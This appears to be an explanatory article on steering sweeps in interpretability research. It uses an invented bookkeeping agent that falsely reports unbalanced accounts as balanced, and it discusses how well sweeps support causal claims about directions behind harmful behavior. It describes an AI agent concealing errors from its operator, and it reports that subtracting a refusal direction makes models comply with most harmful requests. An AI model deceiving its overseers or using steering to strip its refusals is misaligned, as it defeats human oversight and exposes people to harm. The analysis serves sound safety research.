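# Steering Sweeps and Dose-Response Tests for Directions Behind Harmful Model Behavior

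## What a steering sweep is and which causal claims it could support

A steering sweep is an experiment in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a language model's internal state while it generates text, repeats the same task with that vector at a series of strengths, and counts how often some behavior appears at each strength. In safety work the behavior is usually harmful, such as deceiving an operator or cheating on a task. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior.

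Sweeps matter most after a model has misbehaved, in a test or with real users, and an investigator has found a pattern of internal activity that seems to go with the misbehavior. Someone may then propose a sweep to prove that the pattern caused the failure. The sweep pushes the model along the pattern, harder each time, and measures how often the failure occurs. Even if the failure becomes more frequent with each push, that doesn't settle the question, because "caused" can mean several things, some much stronger than others.

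### Activations, directions and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which is thousands of numbers long in a large model. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. An activation is the numerical value of an internal state, and in steering work the word nearly always means the residual stream at one layer and one token. The newest token's activation after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Changing the vector at a middle layer can therefore affect the later layers and alter what the model writes.

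An activation h with several thousand coordinates is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a unit vector d in that space that a researcher takes to represent a concept or disposition. The projection d·h is a single number that measures how far h lies along d. Interpreting directions as concepts relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists refusal, emotion and sentiment among the concepts that researchers suspect models encode as directions. Researchers can run a sweep without fully accepting the hypothesis, because the sweep tests whether the vector changes the behavior.

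A widely used way to find a candidate is the difference in means. The researcher collects examples in which the model shows the behavior and matched examples in which it does not, records the activation at the same layer and token position in each, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average h over examples with the behavior) − (average h over matched examples without it)

Matching matters because the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups, intended or not. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built their vectors from multiple-choice questions and shuffled whether option A or option B stood for the trait they wanted. Without the shuffle, they might have extracted a vector for the letter A.

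*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists other ways to build a steering vector. Activation Addition subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a single contrasting prompt. Inference-Time Intervention shifts only the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that best separate true answers from false ones. Some researchers instead run a principal component analysis over many difference vectors and keep the main axis. Tan and colleagues found no evidence in the literature that other ways of combining the examples work better than a plain average.

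The difference v then serves as the steering vector. During generation the researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. The model's weights stay as they were. Some researchers add the vector at one token only; adding it at each successive token, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, lets it act on the whole response. A negative α pushes the other way.

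A difference-in-means vector has a built-in scale because its length equals the gap between the two group averages along its direction. Setting α = 1 moves the average normal example to the position of the average failing example along that direction, and α = 4 moves it four times as far.

### One sweep from start to finish

In an invented case, a company uses a language model as a bookkeeping agent that checks the day's invoices against the bank statement each night and reports to a human operator. One morning the operator discovers that the agent reported the accounts as balanced when they were not. Investigators rebuild the situation with many sets of invoices, none of which balance, and run the agent on them repeatedly. It makes the same false report in about 6 percent of runs. The investigators pair each failing run with a normal run on the same invoices, record the activation at a middle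 layer just before the agent starts its report, and take the difference between the two groups' averages. They call this difference the concealment direction, though they don't yet know whether it represents concealment.

They then run the sweep, varying only the coefficient α and holding fixed the layer, the tokens at which they add the vector, the instructions, and the rule a judge uses to decide that a report is false. At each of seven values of α, they run the agent 200 times on new invoices that they did not use to build the vector. The judge also marks any output that is garbled or off the task.

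| Coefficient α | False reports | Garbled or off-task outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 0% |
| −1 | 4% | 0% |
| 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17% | 1% |
| 4 | 52% | 6% |
| 8 | 31% | 58% |

The row at zero is the baseline, and the two negative rows show whether steering in the opposite direction makes the failure rarer. The failure rate climbs from 2 to 52 percent, then drops as the output becomes incoherent. With 200 runs per row, the rise from 6 to 9 percent at α = 1 is only about one standard error and could easily be chance, but the rise to 52 percent is too large to be chance.

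The natural range of a projection is the set of values it takes on ordinary, unsteered inputs. Nearly all of the large effects in the table come from the rows at 4 and 8. If no unsteered run of the bookkeeping agent lies more than about two gaps above the normal average, those rows are outside the natural range and describe the model in states it never reaches without steering.

Tan and colleagues published a sweep of this type on 40 datasets, using seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, including zero. They measured the model's relative preference for one of two answer options, whereas an incident investigator would count failures.

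### Five claims, from weak to strong

Investigators could offer the invented table in support of at least five statements. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four of them, under the names association, control, sufficiency and use. "Influence" is a plainer word for what they call control, and anyone looking into an actual incident needs one more claim, about origin. For the bookkeeping agent, the five come to this:

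- Association: the agent's activations lie further along the concealment direction in runs with a false report than in runs with an honest one.
- Influence: pushing the agent along the direction changes how often it makes false reports.
- Sufficiency: giving the direction, in an otherwise normal run, the value it has in failing runs is enough to produce a false report.
- Use: when the agent makes false reports without any steering, its own computation of them depends on the direction.
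- Origin: on the night in question, the false report came about through the direction.

Showing that a direction is associated with a behavior doesn't require steering, only a comparison of projections. But a difference-in-means direction by construction separates the two groups it was computed from, because their average projections onto it differ by exactly its length. Investigators therefore have to show the separation on fresh runs, and Che and Li ask for replication on held-out inputs. Even then, the finding is modest. Barez and colleagues note that work between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in model activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

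A sweep tests the influence claim directly. The investigators changed one thing and the failure rate moved, so the table establishes influence for this agent, on invoices like these, at the coefficients tested.

The dispute is over sufficiency, use and origin. Che and Li argue that studies that validate an interpretation by steering test control but not sufficiency or use. Their evidence comes from a published feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B model that is more active when a question concerns an entity unfamiliar to the model. Steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer far more often. But setting the feature at one token to a value near the top of its natural range raised the rate of declining by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. Setting it to a value beyond its natural range raised the rate by 12 points. Their explanation is that a large edit can act through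 any later computation sensitive to the direction, including computations that ordinary variation never engages.

The row at α = 1 in the invented table is also weak evidence that the direction is not sufficient. At that strength, the average run has the failing runs' value along the direction, but the agent makes a false report only 9 percent of the time. If the direction were sufficient, most of those runs should have produced false reports. The evidence is weak because steering adds the same amount to every run, whereas Che and Li test sufficiency by copying in the value from a matched failing run.

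If the rate of false reports rises during a steering sweep, that is some evidence that the agent uses the direction when it makes false reports on its own. If those reports depend on the direction, pushing along it should change how often they occur, so a flat rate would have counted against the claim. How much the rise supports the claim depends on how many unused directions would also raise the rate, and at α = 4 there may be many. Stronger evidence has to come from removing the direction in runs that fail naturally, or from restoring it after an earlier edit has disturbed it.

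*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports tests of association, influence and use for a direction linked to one of the ways Meta's Llama 3.3 70B responded to a set of test prompts. A simple classifier could predict the behavior from the residual stream before the model wrote anything, with 87 percent cross-validated accuracy, which supports association. Adding the direction raised the behavior's rate from 0 to 86 percent, which supports influence. Deleting the activation's component along the direction cut the natural rate by more than half, which bears on whether the model uses the direction, while a random direction of equal length changed nothing. Without the deletion result, the increase to 86 percent would leave the question of use open.

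The order from weak to strong is only rough. Che and Li found a direction in one model that was nearly sufficient for a behavior, though removing it had little effect. In another model they found the reverse, so neither sufficiency nor use implies the other. Neither establishes origin. An agent might depend on the concealment direction in most of its false reports but have produced this particular one another way. Epidemiologists face the same gap between a population and a patient. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, defines an exposure's effect on one individual as the difference between the outcome with the exposure and the outcome without it, and at least one of those outcomes is always unobservable. Investigators of a language model are somewhat better off because they can replay the run if they have a full record.

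### Where "dose-response" comes from, and what changes when the experimenter sets the dose

The term "dose-response" comes from toxicology and pharmacology, where an experimenter gives a substance in increasing amounts and plots the effect against the amount. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed a "biological gradient, or dose-response curve" among nine viewpoints for judging whether an association with disease is causal.

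His example was smoking. Yearly lung cancer deaths per thousand doctors were 0.07 among non-smokers, 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Nobody had assigned the doctors their cigarettes, so a critic could suppose that some hidden feature of their lives led them both to smoke and to fall ill. The gradient makes this less plausible, because the hidden feature would also have to track the number of cigarettes, but it doesn't rule it out. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, warn that a common cause can easily produce a gradient. For example, if people in more crowded housing drink more and also catch more tuberculosis, tuberculosis will rise step by step with drinking even if drinking has no effect on it.

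In a steering sweep the experimenter chooses α. Nothing in the prompt or the model influences the choice, and the same tasks can run at every coefficient, so no hidden common cause can link the dose to the failure rate. Epidemiologists get this protection from randomized trials, where, as Höfler notes, confounding bias cannot occur, though chance imbalances can. Hill thought that experiment might supply the strongest support for a causal claim. Two well-measured rows, say α = 0 and α = 4, are therefore enough to show that the dose influences the failure rate. An investigator who presents the smooth climb across all seven rows as Hill's gradient is crediting it with ruling out a common cause, which the design had already done.

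A rise in failure rate with steering strength is better evidence about the model's ordinary behavior if it begins within the range of projections seen in unsteered runs than if it begins beyond it. Unsteered runs also differ in how far they lie along the direction, so investigators can plot failure rate against projection for those runs and compare this natural curve with the steered one. If the direction drives failures in ordinary operation, the two curves should be close wherever their ranges of projection overlap. A much flatter steered curve suggests that something else correlated with the projection causes the failures.

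Nobody was steering the model on the night of the false report, so something other than the direction may well have caused it. Suppose the agent had wasted most of its permitted steps early in the run. Having few steps left might raise the projection on the concealment direction and separately lead the agent to skip its final check and report that the accounts balanced. Across unsteered runs, the projection and the false reports would then rise together, as drinking and tuberculosis do in the crowded housing. The direction would pass a test of association on fresh runs, and the sweep would show influence, as the table does, even though the false report came from a skipped check.

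## Why failure rates rise, level off and fall as the coefficient grows

In the invented sweep of the bookkeeping agent, false reports became more frequent up to α = 4 and then less frequent at α = 8. Both changes follow from general facts about how a language model turns activations into text. The explanation depends very little on whether the steering vector represents concealment, so the shape of the curve is weaker evidence about the vector than it seems.

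### Small doses

Hold the prompt and the steered layer fixed, and let f(h) be the probability that the run ends in the failure when the activation at that layer is h. The later layers of a transformer consist almost entirely of smooth operations, so a small change in h produces a small and nearly proportional change in f:

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α v·∇f

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The linear approximation drops the terms in α² and above, so its error shrinks quickly as α approaches zero. A sweep averages f over many prompts, so the slope of its curve at α = 0 is v·∇f with the gradient averaged over those prompts.

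The product v·∇f equals the length of v times the length of ∇f times the cosine of the angle between them. The gradient's direction is called the effective direction. A steering vector with a positive cosine to this direction gives a graded rise in failures. If the cosine is negative, failures fall as α grows and rise when α goes below zero. A vector with cosine 0.25 has a quarter of the slope of an equally long vector along the effective direction, so it gives the same curve at four times the dose. Up to sixteen mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.25 with the same gradient, because the squares of these cosines sum to at most 1. In the first-order account, sixteen investigators could each steer with a different one of these vectors, all equally long, obtain identical curves, and propose sixteen unrelated directions as the cause.

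To first order, adding a component perpendicular to the gradient doesn't change the curve. For example, if v lies along the gradient and w is perpendicular to it and ten times as long as v, then v and v + w are about 84 degrees apart but give the same first-order curve.

The invented table behaves much as this account predicts when its percentages are converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A straight line fits better on that scale because a probability can't go above 1. A line that passes through the observed 6 percent at α = 0 and gains 0.66 in log-odds per unit of α predicts false-report rates of 1.7, 3.2, 11, 19 and 47 percent at α = −2, −1, 1, 2 and 4. The table has 2, 4, 9, 17 and 52 percent, and with 200 runs per row, none of these is more than about one and a half standard errors from the line. The steepening climb in the table is therefore roughly a straight line in log-odds, and a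 baseline and a slope summarize all six rows. The slope gives the investigators one equation about a vector with thousands of coordinates.

The effective direction also changes as the model writes. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) recompute the gradient of a confidence score at each generated token and move the activation one small step along it. Accuracy rose by a modest 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points on four sets of reasoning questions with two small models. The best step length depended on the question set. For Llama 3.2 1B it was 0.3 on one set and 0.03 on another, and for Qwen 2.5 3B it ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. A fixed steering vector can't adjust in this way, so its cosine with the gradient varies between tokens and prompts, and the sweep records the average.

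### Why a smooth curve cannot identify the direction

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it predict the same observations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are non-identifiable from their effects on a model's output. Their proof uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates of change of each next-token score (logit) with respect to each coordinate of the activation. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so to first order v and v + v₀ change every score equally, and infinitely many vectors produce the same dose-response curve.

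This equivalence is stricter than the one in the sixteen-investigator example, because it requires the entire output distribution to stay the same, whereas a sweep records only how often one failure occurs. A vector must leave every token's score unchanged on every prompt, even though J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that most of activation space has this property, since activations in Llama 3.1 8B vary appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that the output is insensitive to the dimensions in which activations barely vary. An investigator who measures a single failure rate doesn't need this estimate, because that rate has one average gradient and a small-dose sweep can't detect any vector perpendicular to it.

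Their experiments are less conclusive than their proof. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B toward five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Across 100 held-out prompts, the trait scores differed by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, below the usual threshold for even a small effect. The two curves also stayed close together in a sweep from α = 0 to 3. But if v is several units long, adding a vector of length 1 changes it little, which might explain the small difference.

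Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested a perpendicular vector as long as v, and the results suggest the opposite. Adding it shifted Qwen's next-token scores 85 to 105 percent as much as steering with v had, and Llama's 54 to 84 percent as much. They stress a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores 27 to 53 percent less than replacing v with a random vector of equal length. Geometry accounts for most of that difference. Adding a perpendicular vector of length |v| moves the activation by |v|, while replacing v with a nearly perpendicular vector of the same length moves it by √2 |v|. A model equally sensitive in every direction would therefore show a ratio of 0.71 between the two score shifts. Qwen's five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73, and only Llama's, at 0.47 to 0.68, are clearly lower.

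Large perpendicular additions change what these models write, even if they change the measured trait less. By the first-order argument, a smooth rise in failure rate during a sweep shows that the vector has a positive component along the gradient. It doesn't show that the vector is the gradient, or that the model's failures without steering depend on it.

### Large doses

The log-odds line fits the bookkeeping agent well up to α = 4, but at α = 8 it predicts 93 percent false reports, three times the 31 percent in the table. The line assumes that every output is either a false report or an honest one, but 58 percent of the outputs at α = 8 are garbled or off the task.

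Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive what happens when several options compete. They analyze a simplified model in which each context has its own freely trained vector and a single matrix converts that vector into scores for the possible next tokens. Concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens. In this model, steering with a difference-in-means vector adds αM(z) to the score of token z. The quantity M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the contexts that express the concept, minus its average log-probability in the contexts that don't. If s_z is the unsteered score, the steered probability is

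p_z(α) = exp(s_z + αM(z)) / Σ_y exp(s_y + αM(y))

where the sum runs over all the options y. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

d log p_z / dα = M(z) − E[M]

where E[M] is the average of M over the options, weighted by their current probabilities. Differentiating E[M] in turn gives the variance of M under those probabilities, and a variance is never negative. So E[M] can only rise as α grows.

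An option's probability rises as long as its M is above the average. Once the rising average passes its M, the probability keeps falling, so each option has at most one peak. Only the option with the largest M gains probability at every dose, and the option with the smallest M loses probability at every dose.

An example with three outcomes reproduces the rise and fall in failure rates. A benign answer has a score of 0 and M = 0, a harmful answer has a score of −2 and M = 1, and degenerate text (garbled or off-task output) has a score of −6 and M = 2.

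| α | Benign | Harmful | Degenerate | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 1.40 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 11.9% | 87.9% | 1.88 |

The harmful share peaks at α = 3, where the average of M reaches the harmful answer's value of 1. By α = 6 the share has returned to its starting level. An investigator who tested only α = 0 and α = 6 would conclude that the vector had no effect on harmful answers.

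The height and position of the peak depend heavily on the score of degenerate text. Lowering that score from −6 to −10, with nothing else changed, moves the peak harmful share to 91 percent at α = 5. The vector's relation to harmful answers is the same in both versions. A difference between two steering vectors' highest failure rates may therefore reflect how soon each one garbles the text more than how each one relates to harmful answers.

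The shape of the curve also depends on how the model picks its output. If it always takes the most likely option instead of sampling, the failure rate changes abruptly, even though the underlying probabilities change smoothly. With the same three outcomes, the agent gives benign answers below α = 2, harmful ones between 2 and 4, and degenerate text above 4.

Researchers also attribute the decline at large coefficients to the abnormal internal states that strong steering creates. These states probably contribute in real models, but in the example a third option with a larger M is enough to cause the decline without them.

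### Why some curves level off instead

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve without peaking. This is consistent with each option having a single peak, because the total for a group of tokens can keep rising while individual tokens in it peak and fall. The total rises as long as every token in the group has a larger M than every token outside it. In the three-outcome example, harmful and degenerate text together meet this condition, and their combined share rises from 12 percent at α = 0 to 53 percent at α = 2, 79 percent at α = 3, 94 percent at α = 4 and nearly 100 percent at α = 6.

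A sweep can therefore show a plateau or a peak depending on what the judge counts as a failure. Suppose the degenerate text consists of fragments about lies and hidden money. The measured failure rate will rise steadily to a ceiling if the judge accepts any mention of concealment, but will peak and then fall if the judge accepts only coherent false reports. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a permissive judge that accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense.

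They tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and steered toward twelve concepts that included evil, lying and sycophancy. The single peak for individual tokens appeared across models and concepts. The S-shaped rise was less dependable. They describe it as more often true than false, with cleaner curves for joy than for lying. When they steered the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 toward evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of it.

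A curve can also level off because of the model's architecture. Before computing the scores for the next token, a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size. When αv is far larger than everything else in the residual stream, the rescaled vector points in nearly the same direction as v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in this limit the output distribution no longer depends on the prompt. The failure rate then settles at some constant, high or low, regardless of what the agent's invoices contain. A plateau at extreme doses therefore reflects the vector and the output layer, and is not evidence about how the agent handles its books.

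Their analysis also explains why small doses can change the failure rate well before they visibly damage the text. They measure the general damage from steering by the cross-entropy, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text. For small α, the increase in this error is proportional to α², while the change in the failure rate is proportional to α. Doubling the dose from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore quadruples the added error but only doubles the effect on failures.

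In a real model, M(z) isn't constant as the theory assumes, because the later layers' response to steering changes with the dose. Even where the single-peak result holds exactly, it applies only to one response to one prompt. A failure rate pools many responses and prompts whose peaks lie at different doses, so it can have two peaks or a long flat top.

### A sweep of fifty behaviors

The broadest test of these shapes is Bas and Novak's *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), later retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors in five categories: personas such as pirates and vegan advocates, personality traits, misalignment behaviors such as deception and manipulation, style cues such as capitalization, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behavior, they computed a difference in means at layer 15 from 200 examples. They varied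 the coefficient from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

The trait score followed an inverted U, rising at small coefficients, peaking at low to moderate values, and then declining, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily toward zero. This matches the three-outcome example, where degenerate text replaces text that shows the trait. Personas and style cues reached the highest peaks. Personality traits and misalignment behaviors peaked lower and declined earlier, and public figures did worst.

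Bas and Novak's sweep started at a coefficient of 1, which for a difference-in-means vector already adds the full difference between the two groups' means. Much of the range up to 20 is probably past the peak, which would explain why they found that the trait score fell as the coefficient rose for most personas. Their data provide little evidence about coefficients near zero, where the first-order account applies, or about negative coefficients.

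A minority of behaviors, mostly matters of formatting, kept scoring higher with stronger steering, likely because garbled text can still satisfy a formatting rule. Nonsense with double spaces between the words is still double-spaced, so the judge has no reason to lower its score as coherence collapses. Incoherence does make a persona, such as a pirate, less convincing.

Bas and Novak's results on misalignment behaviors are hard to reconcile. In their sweep, these behaviors are among those that peak low and decay early. In a separate comparison with prompting, they rank hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy among the most steerable behaviors, and steering raises the hallucination score more than 60 points above a prompted model's. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, since a model trained to be honest doesn't score high on hallucination when it is only asked to hallucinate.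 But personality traits also average 90.8 under steering in that comparison and personas 67.1, while in the sweep personas peak higher than personality traits. The overall inverted U is safer to rely on than the ranking of categories.

The amount of data behind the vector also mattered. In the plotted case, the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at low coefficients, and vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering. The small-dose derivation suggests that noise is the reason, since an average over few examples contains a lot of it, nearly all perpendicular to the gradient. At small doses the noise doesn't affect the curve, but it makes the vector longer, and at large doses it pushes the model away from sensible text without adding to the trait. A peak at a low coefficient may therefore indicate a noisy vector.

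### What each shape is evidence for

Investigators want to test the use claim, the claim that the direction is part of the model's own route to the failure. To weigh a curve as evidence, they divide the probability of seeing such a curve if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds they gave the claim before the sweep unchanged, and a ratio of 3 triples them.

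The numbers below are guesses for a difference-in-means vector in a case like the bookkeeping agent's, and another investigator might choose different ones. The last column assumes the investigators gave the use claim a 20 percent chance of being true before the sweep.

| Shape of the curve | Probability if it is the route | Probability if it is not | Ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 29% |
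| Rises, then levels off | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 29% |
| Rises, then falls (inverted U) | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Flat within the natural range, then rises (threshold) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Flat throughout | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 8% |

The most important guess is how often a direction that is not the route would still raise the failure rate from the smallest doses, set here at 50 percent in total. This figure can't be small, because some of the unintended differences in a difference-in-means vector probably overlap with the gradient. Even a vector with cosine 0.25 to the true route would produce a good curve. Investigators can replace part of the guess with a measurement by sweeping random directions of equal length, although these overlap less with the gradient than a difference in means does. If almost none of them raised the failure rate, the ratio for a rising curve would go up.

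The ratio hardly depends on whether a rising curve keeps rising, levels off or turns down. The curve's shape depends on the range of coefficients, what the judge counts and how soon the text degenerates, and all three would have much the same effect on a direction that the model never uses. An inverted U is easily mistaken for a sign that the model resists strong steering. In the invented sweep, false reports fall to 31 percent at α = 8, but if the judge counts garbled outputs separately, 31 of every 42 readable outputs (74 percent) are still false reports, compared with 55 percent at α = 4.

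If the failure rate starts to change only beyond the natural range, that threshold counts against the use claim, because unsteered failures occur within the range. But a threshold can also appear only because failures are rare. If a failure has a true rate of 0.1 percent at α = 0 and its log-odds rise smoothly by 1 per unit of α, 200 runs per coefficient will produce on average 0.2 failures at α = 0, 1.5 at α = 2 and 10 at α = 4, so the curve will look flat and then rise suddenly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues make the same point about concepts whose tokens are too unlikely to turn up in samples. Some thresholds may be real. The online essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a window between steering so weak that the model recovers and steering so strong that it loses its abilities, and suggests that this window may narrow over time.

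A flat curve changes the estimate of the direction's causal role more than any other shape does, but it isn't conclusive. The failure might need two conditions at once, such as a high projection on the concealment direction and very few steps left. Raising the projection alone would then do nothing in runs with steps to spare. The gradients on different prompts might point in opposite directions and cancel in the average. The sweep may also have too few runs. With 200 runs per coefficient, a rise from 6 to 12 percent is only about two standard errors, so a direction that doubles the agent's rate of false reports could easily produce a curve that looks flat.

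## Measuring the dose and the response

In the invented table, the bookkeeping agent made false reports in 52 percent of runs at α = 4. To interpret that row, a reader needs to know how far α = 4 moved the activation, how the judge identified false reports, and how much of the 52 percent could be due to chance.

### What a bare coefficient leaves out

Adding αv to an activation moves it by |α| times the length of v, so the same α moves activations different distances when vectors differ in length. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports working coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model under the same protocol. The paper attributes most of the gap to different conventions for vector length and recommends publishing that length with the coefficient. This is good advice, but the paper's steering formula already divides each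 vector by its length, so its coefficient equals the distance moved. The gap is more likely due to larger activations in the Gemma model.

The size of the activation matters because a push of 10 units is large for an activation of length 30 and small for one of length 300. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. With a fixed raw coefficient, the length of the added vector ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the activation's length across models, and steering seemed to become more effective as models grew. This trend came from combining raw units, a hand-picked layer and strength, and a score that used only the probability of the first token, and correcting any one of these choices removed it.

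The dose also depends on how many tokens and layers are steered. A vector applied at every generated token is added hundreds of times in a long output. Pushes at several layers accumulate in the residual stream, so ten consecutive layers that each push by 5 percent of the activation's length can displace it by about 50 percent at the last layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that steering at early layers gave more erratic curves than steering at middle or late ones.

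### Three units for the dose

Researchers express the distance moved in three units. Raw α counts multiples of the steering vector. The fraction r compares the distance with the mean activation norm ‖h‖, the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. The number of standard deviations, z, compares it with σ, the spread of the projection d·h over unsteered runs. The conversions are

distance = |α| ‖v‖,  r = distance / ‖h‖,  z = distance / σ = r‖h‖ / σ

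When v has length 1, the formula for r reduces to α = r‖h‖.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's activations have a norm of 100 at the steered layer, the projection has a natural spread of 2, and the concealment vector has a length of 5. The coefficients in the invented table then convert as follows, with one much larger coefficient added for comparison.

| Raw α | Distance | Fraction r of the norm | Standard deviations |
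|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 40 | 200 | 2 | 100 |

A seemingly moderate push of 20 percent of the norm is ten standard deviations in this example because the activation's length is spread over many dimensions. If an activation of length 100 spreads its length evenly over 2,500 perpendicular directions, its typical component along each one is 100/√2,500 = 2. A push of r times the norm along a single direction is then r√2,500, or 50r, standard deviations. Researchers have steered features for unfamiliar entities at r = 2, which would be 100 standard deviations with these numbers.

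Fractions of the norm are useful for comparing layers and models, though sources compute them in slightly different ways. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) multiplies r by the average norm in a validation set. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each push by the norm of that token's activation and sweeps r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Equal fractions can have different effects. The coefficient in *Look Before You Steer* (2026) multiplies the activation norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients added vectors 2.5 times as long at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

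Standard deviations (σ) are the right unit for judging whether a dose lies within the natural range, which matters for the sufficiency and use claims. Investigators have to state which unsteered runs they used to measure σ, because a mixture of ordinary conversations will give a different value from a set of bookkeeping runs. They should also report the largest projection they observed, since a skewed distribution can extend much further on one side than you would expect from σ. Where σ is missing, the gap between group averages is a rough substitute. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model, reports activation norms of 244 to 391 and difference-in-means vectors of length 33 to 59. A dose of one full norm would have been about seven times as long as those vectors, so the paper scales its doses to the vectors instead.

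### A model for reporting the dose

The appendix to Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, is a good example of how to report doses. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, along the difference between average activations on requests that call for refusal and on requests that don't. Subtracting this vector makes the models comply with harmful requests. They scaled every vector to length 1 and added it at the input of layer 16, at the last prompt token and at every generated token. They had defined their doses at layer 13 in earlier runs, so they multiplied each dose by the ratio of median activation norms at the two layers, 1.360 for Tülu and 1.140 for Llama.

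For each dose, they report the compliance rate on 100 prompts with its standard error, along with the shares of degenerate and off-topic responses. The rows below are for Tülu on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, using a vector built from all their data. The standard errors are 3 to 5 points.

| Dose subtracted | Judged compliant | Degenerate | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
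| 4 | 38% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 91% | 27% | 1% |
| 10 | 62% | 78% | 5% |
| 12 | 26% | 100% | 1% |

Without steering, Tülu complied with 3 percent of these requests. Bodin and colleagues print a rate in gray when more than 10 percent of responses are degenerate, so a reader would take 79 percent as the highest usable rate here.

They also find each prompt's flip dose, the lowest dose at which the response shows the target behavior without degenerating, and convert the median into multiples of the original vector. For the vector in the table, the median flip dose on HarmBench is 5, or 1.55 times the gap between the two groups, so steering by one full gap was too weak to flip the response to the median harmful request. Within single datasets in Tülu, the two groups are 3.3 standard deviations apart on average. If the pooled vector separates them about as well, the median prompt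 flipped at roughly five standard deviations.

The conversion also shows how raw coefficients mislead. Two of their vectors, built from the datasets WildJailbreak and Do-Not-Answer, have lengths of 5.90 and 2.83, and both flip the median HarmBench prompt at a dose of 5. The longer vector needs a raw coefficient of 1.15 and the shorter one 2.40, so the longer one would seem about twice as effective, although both move the activation equally far.

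The median flip dose covers only the prompts that flipped, so it has to be reported with the share that never did. Testing many doses also makes false flips more likely. If each prompt had an independent 2 percent chance of a false flip at each of twelve doses, about 22 percent of prompts would flip at least once even if steering did nothing. Rates reported separately for each dose don't have this problem.

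### Failures, normal outputs and incoherent outputs

Investigators should classify every output as failure, no failure, or incoherent, and calculate each category's rate as a share of all runs at that dose.

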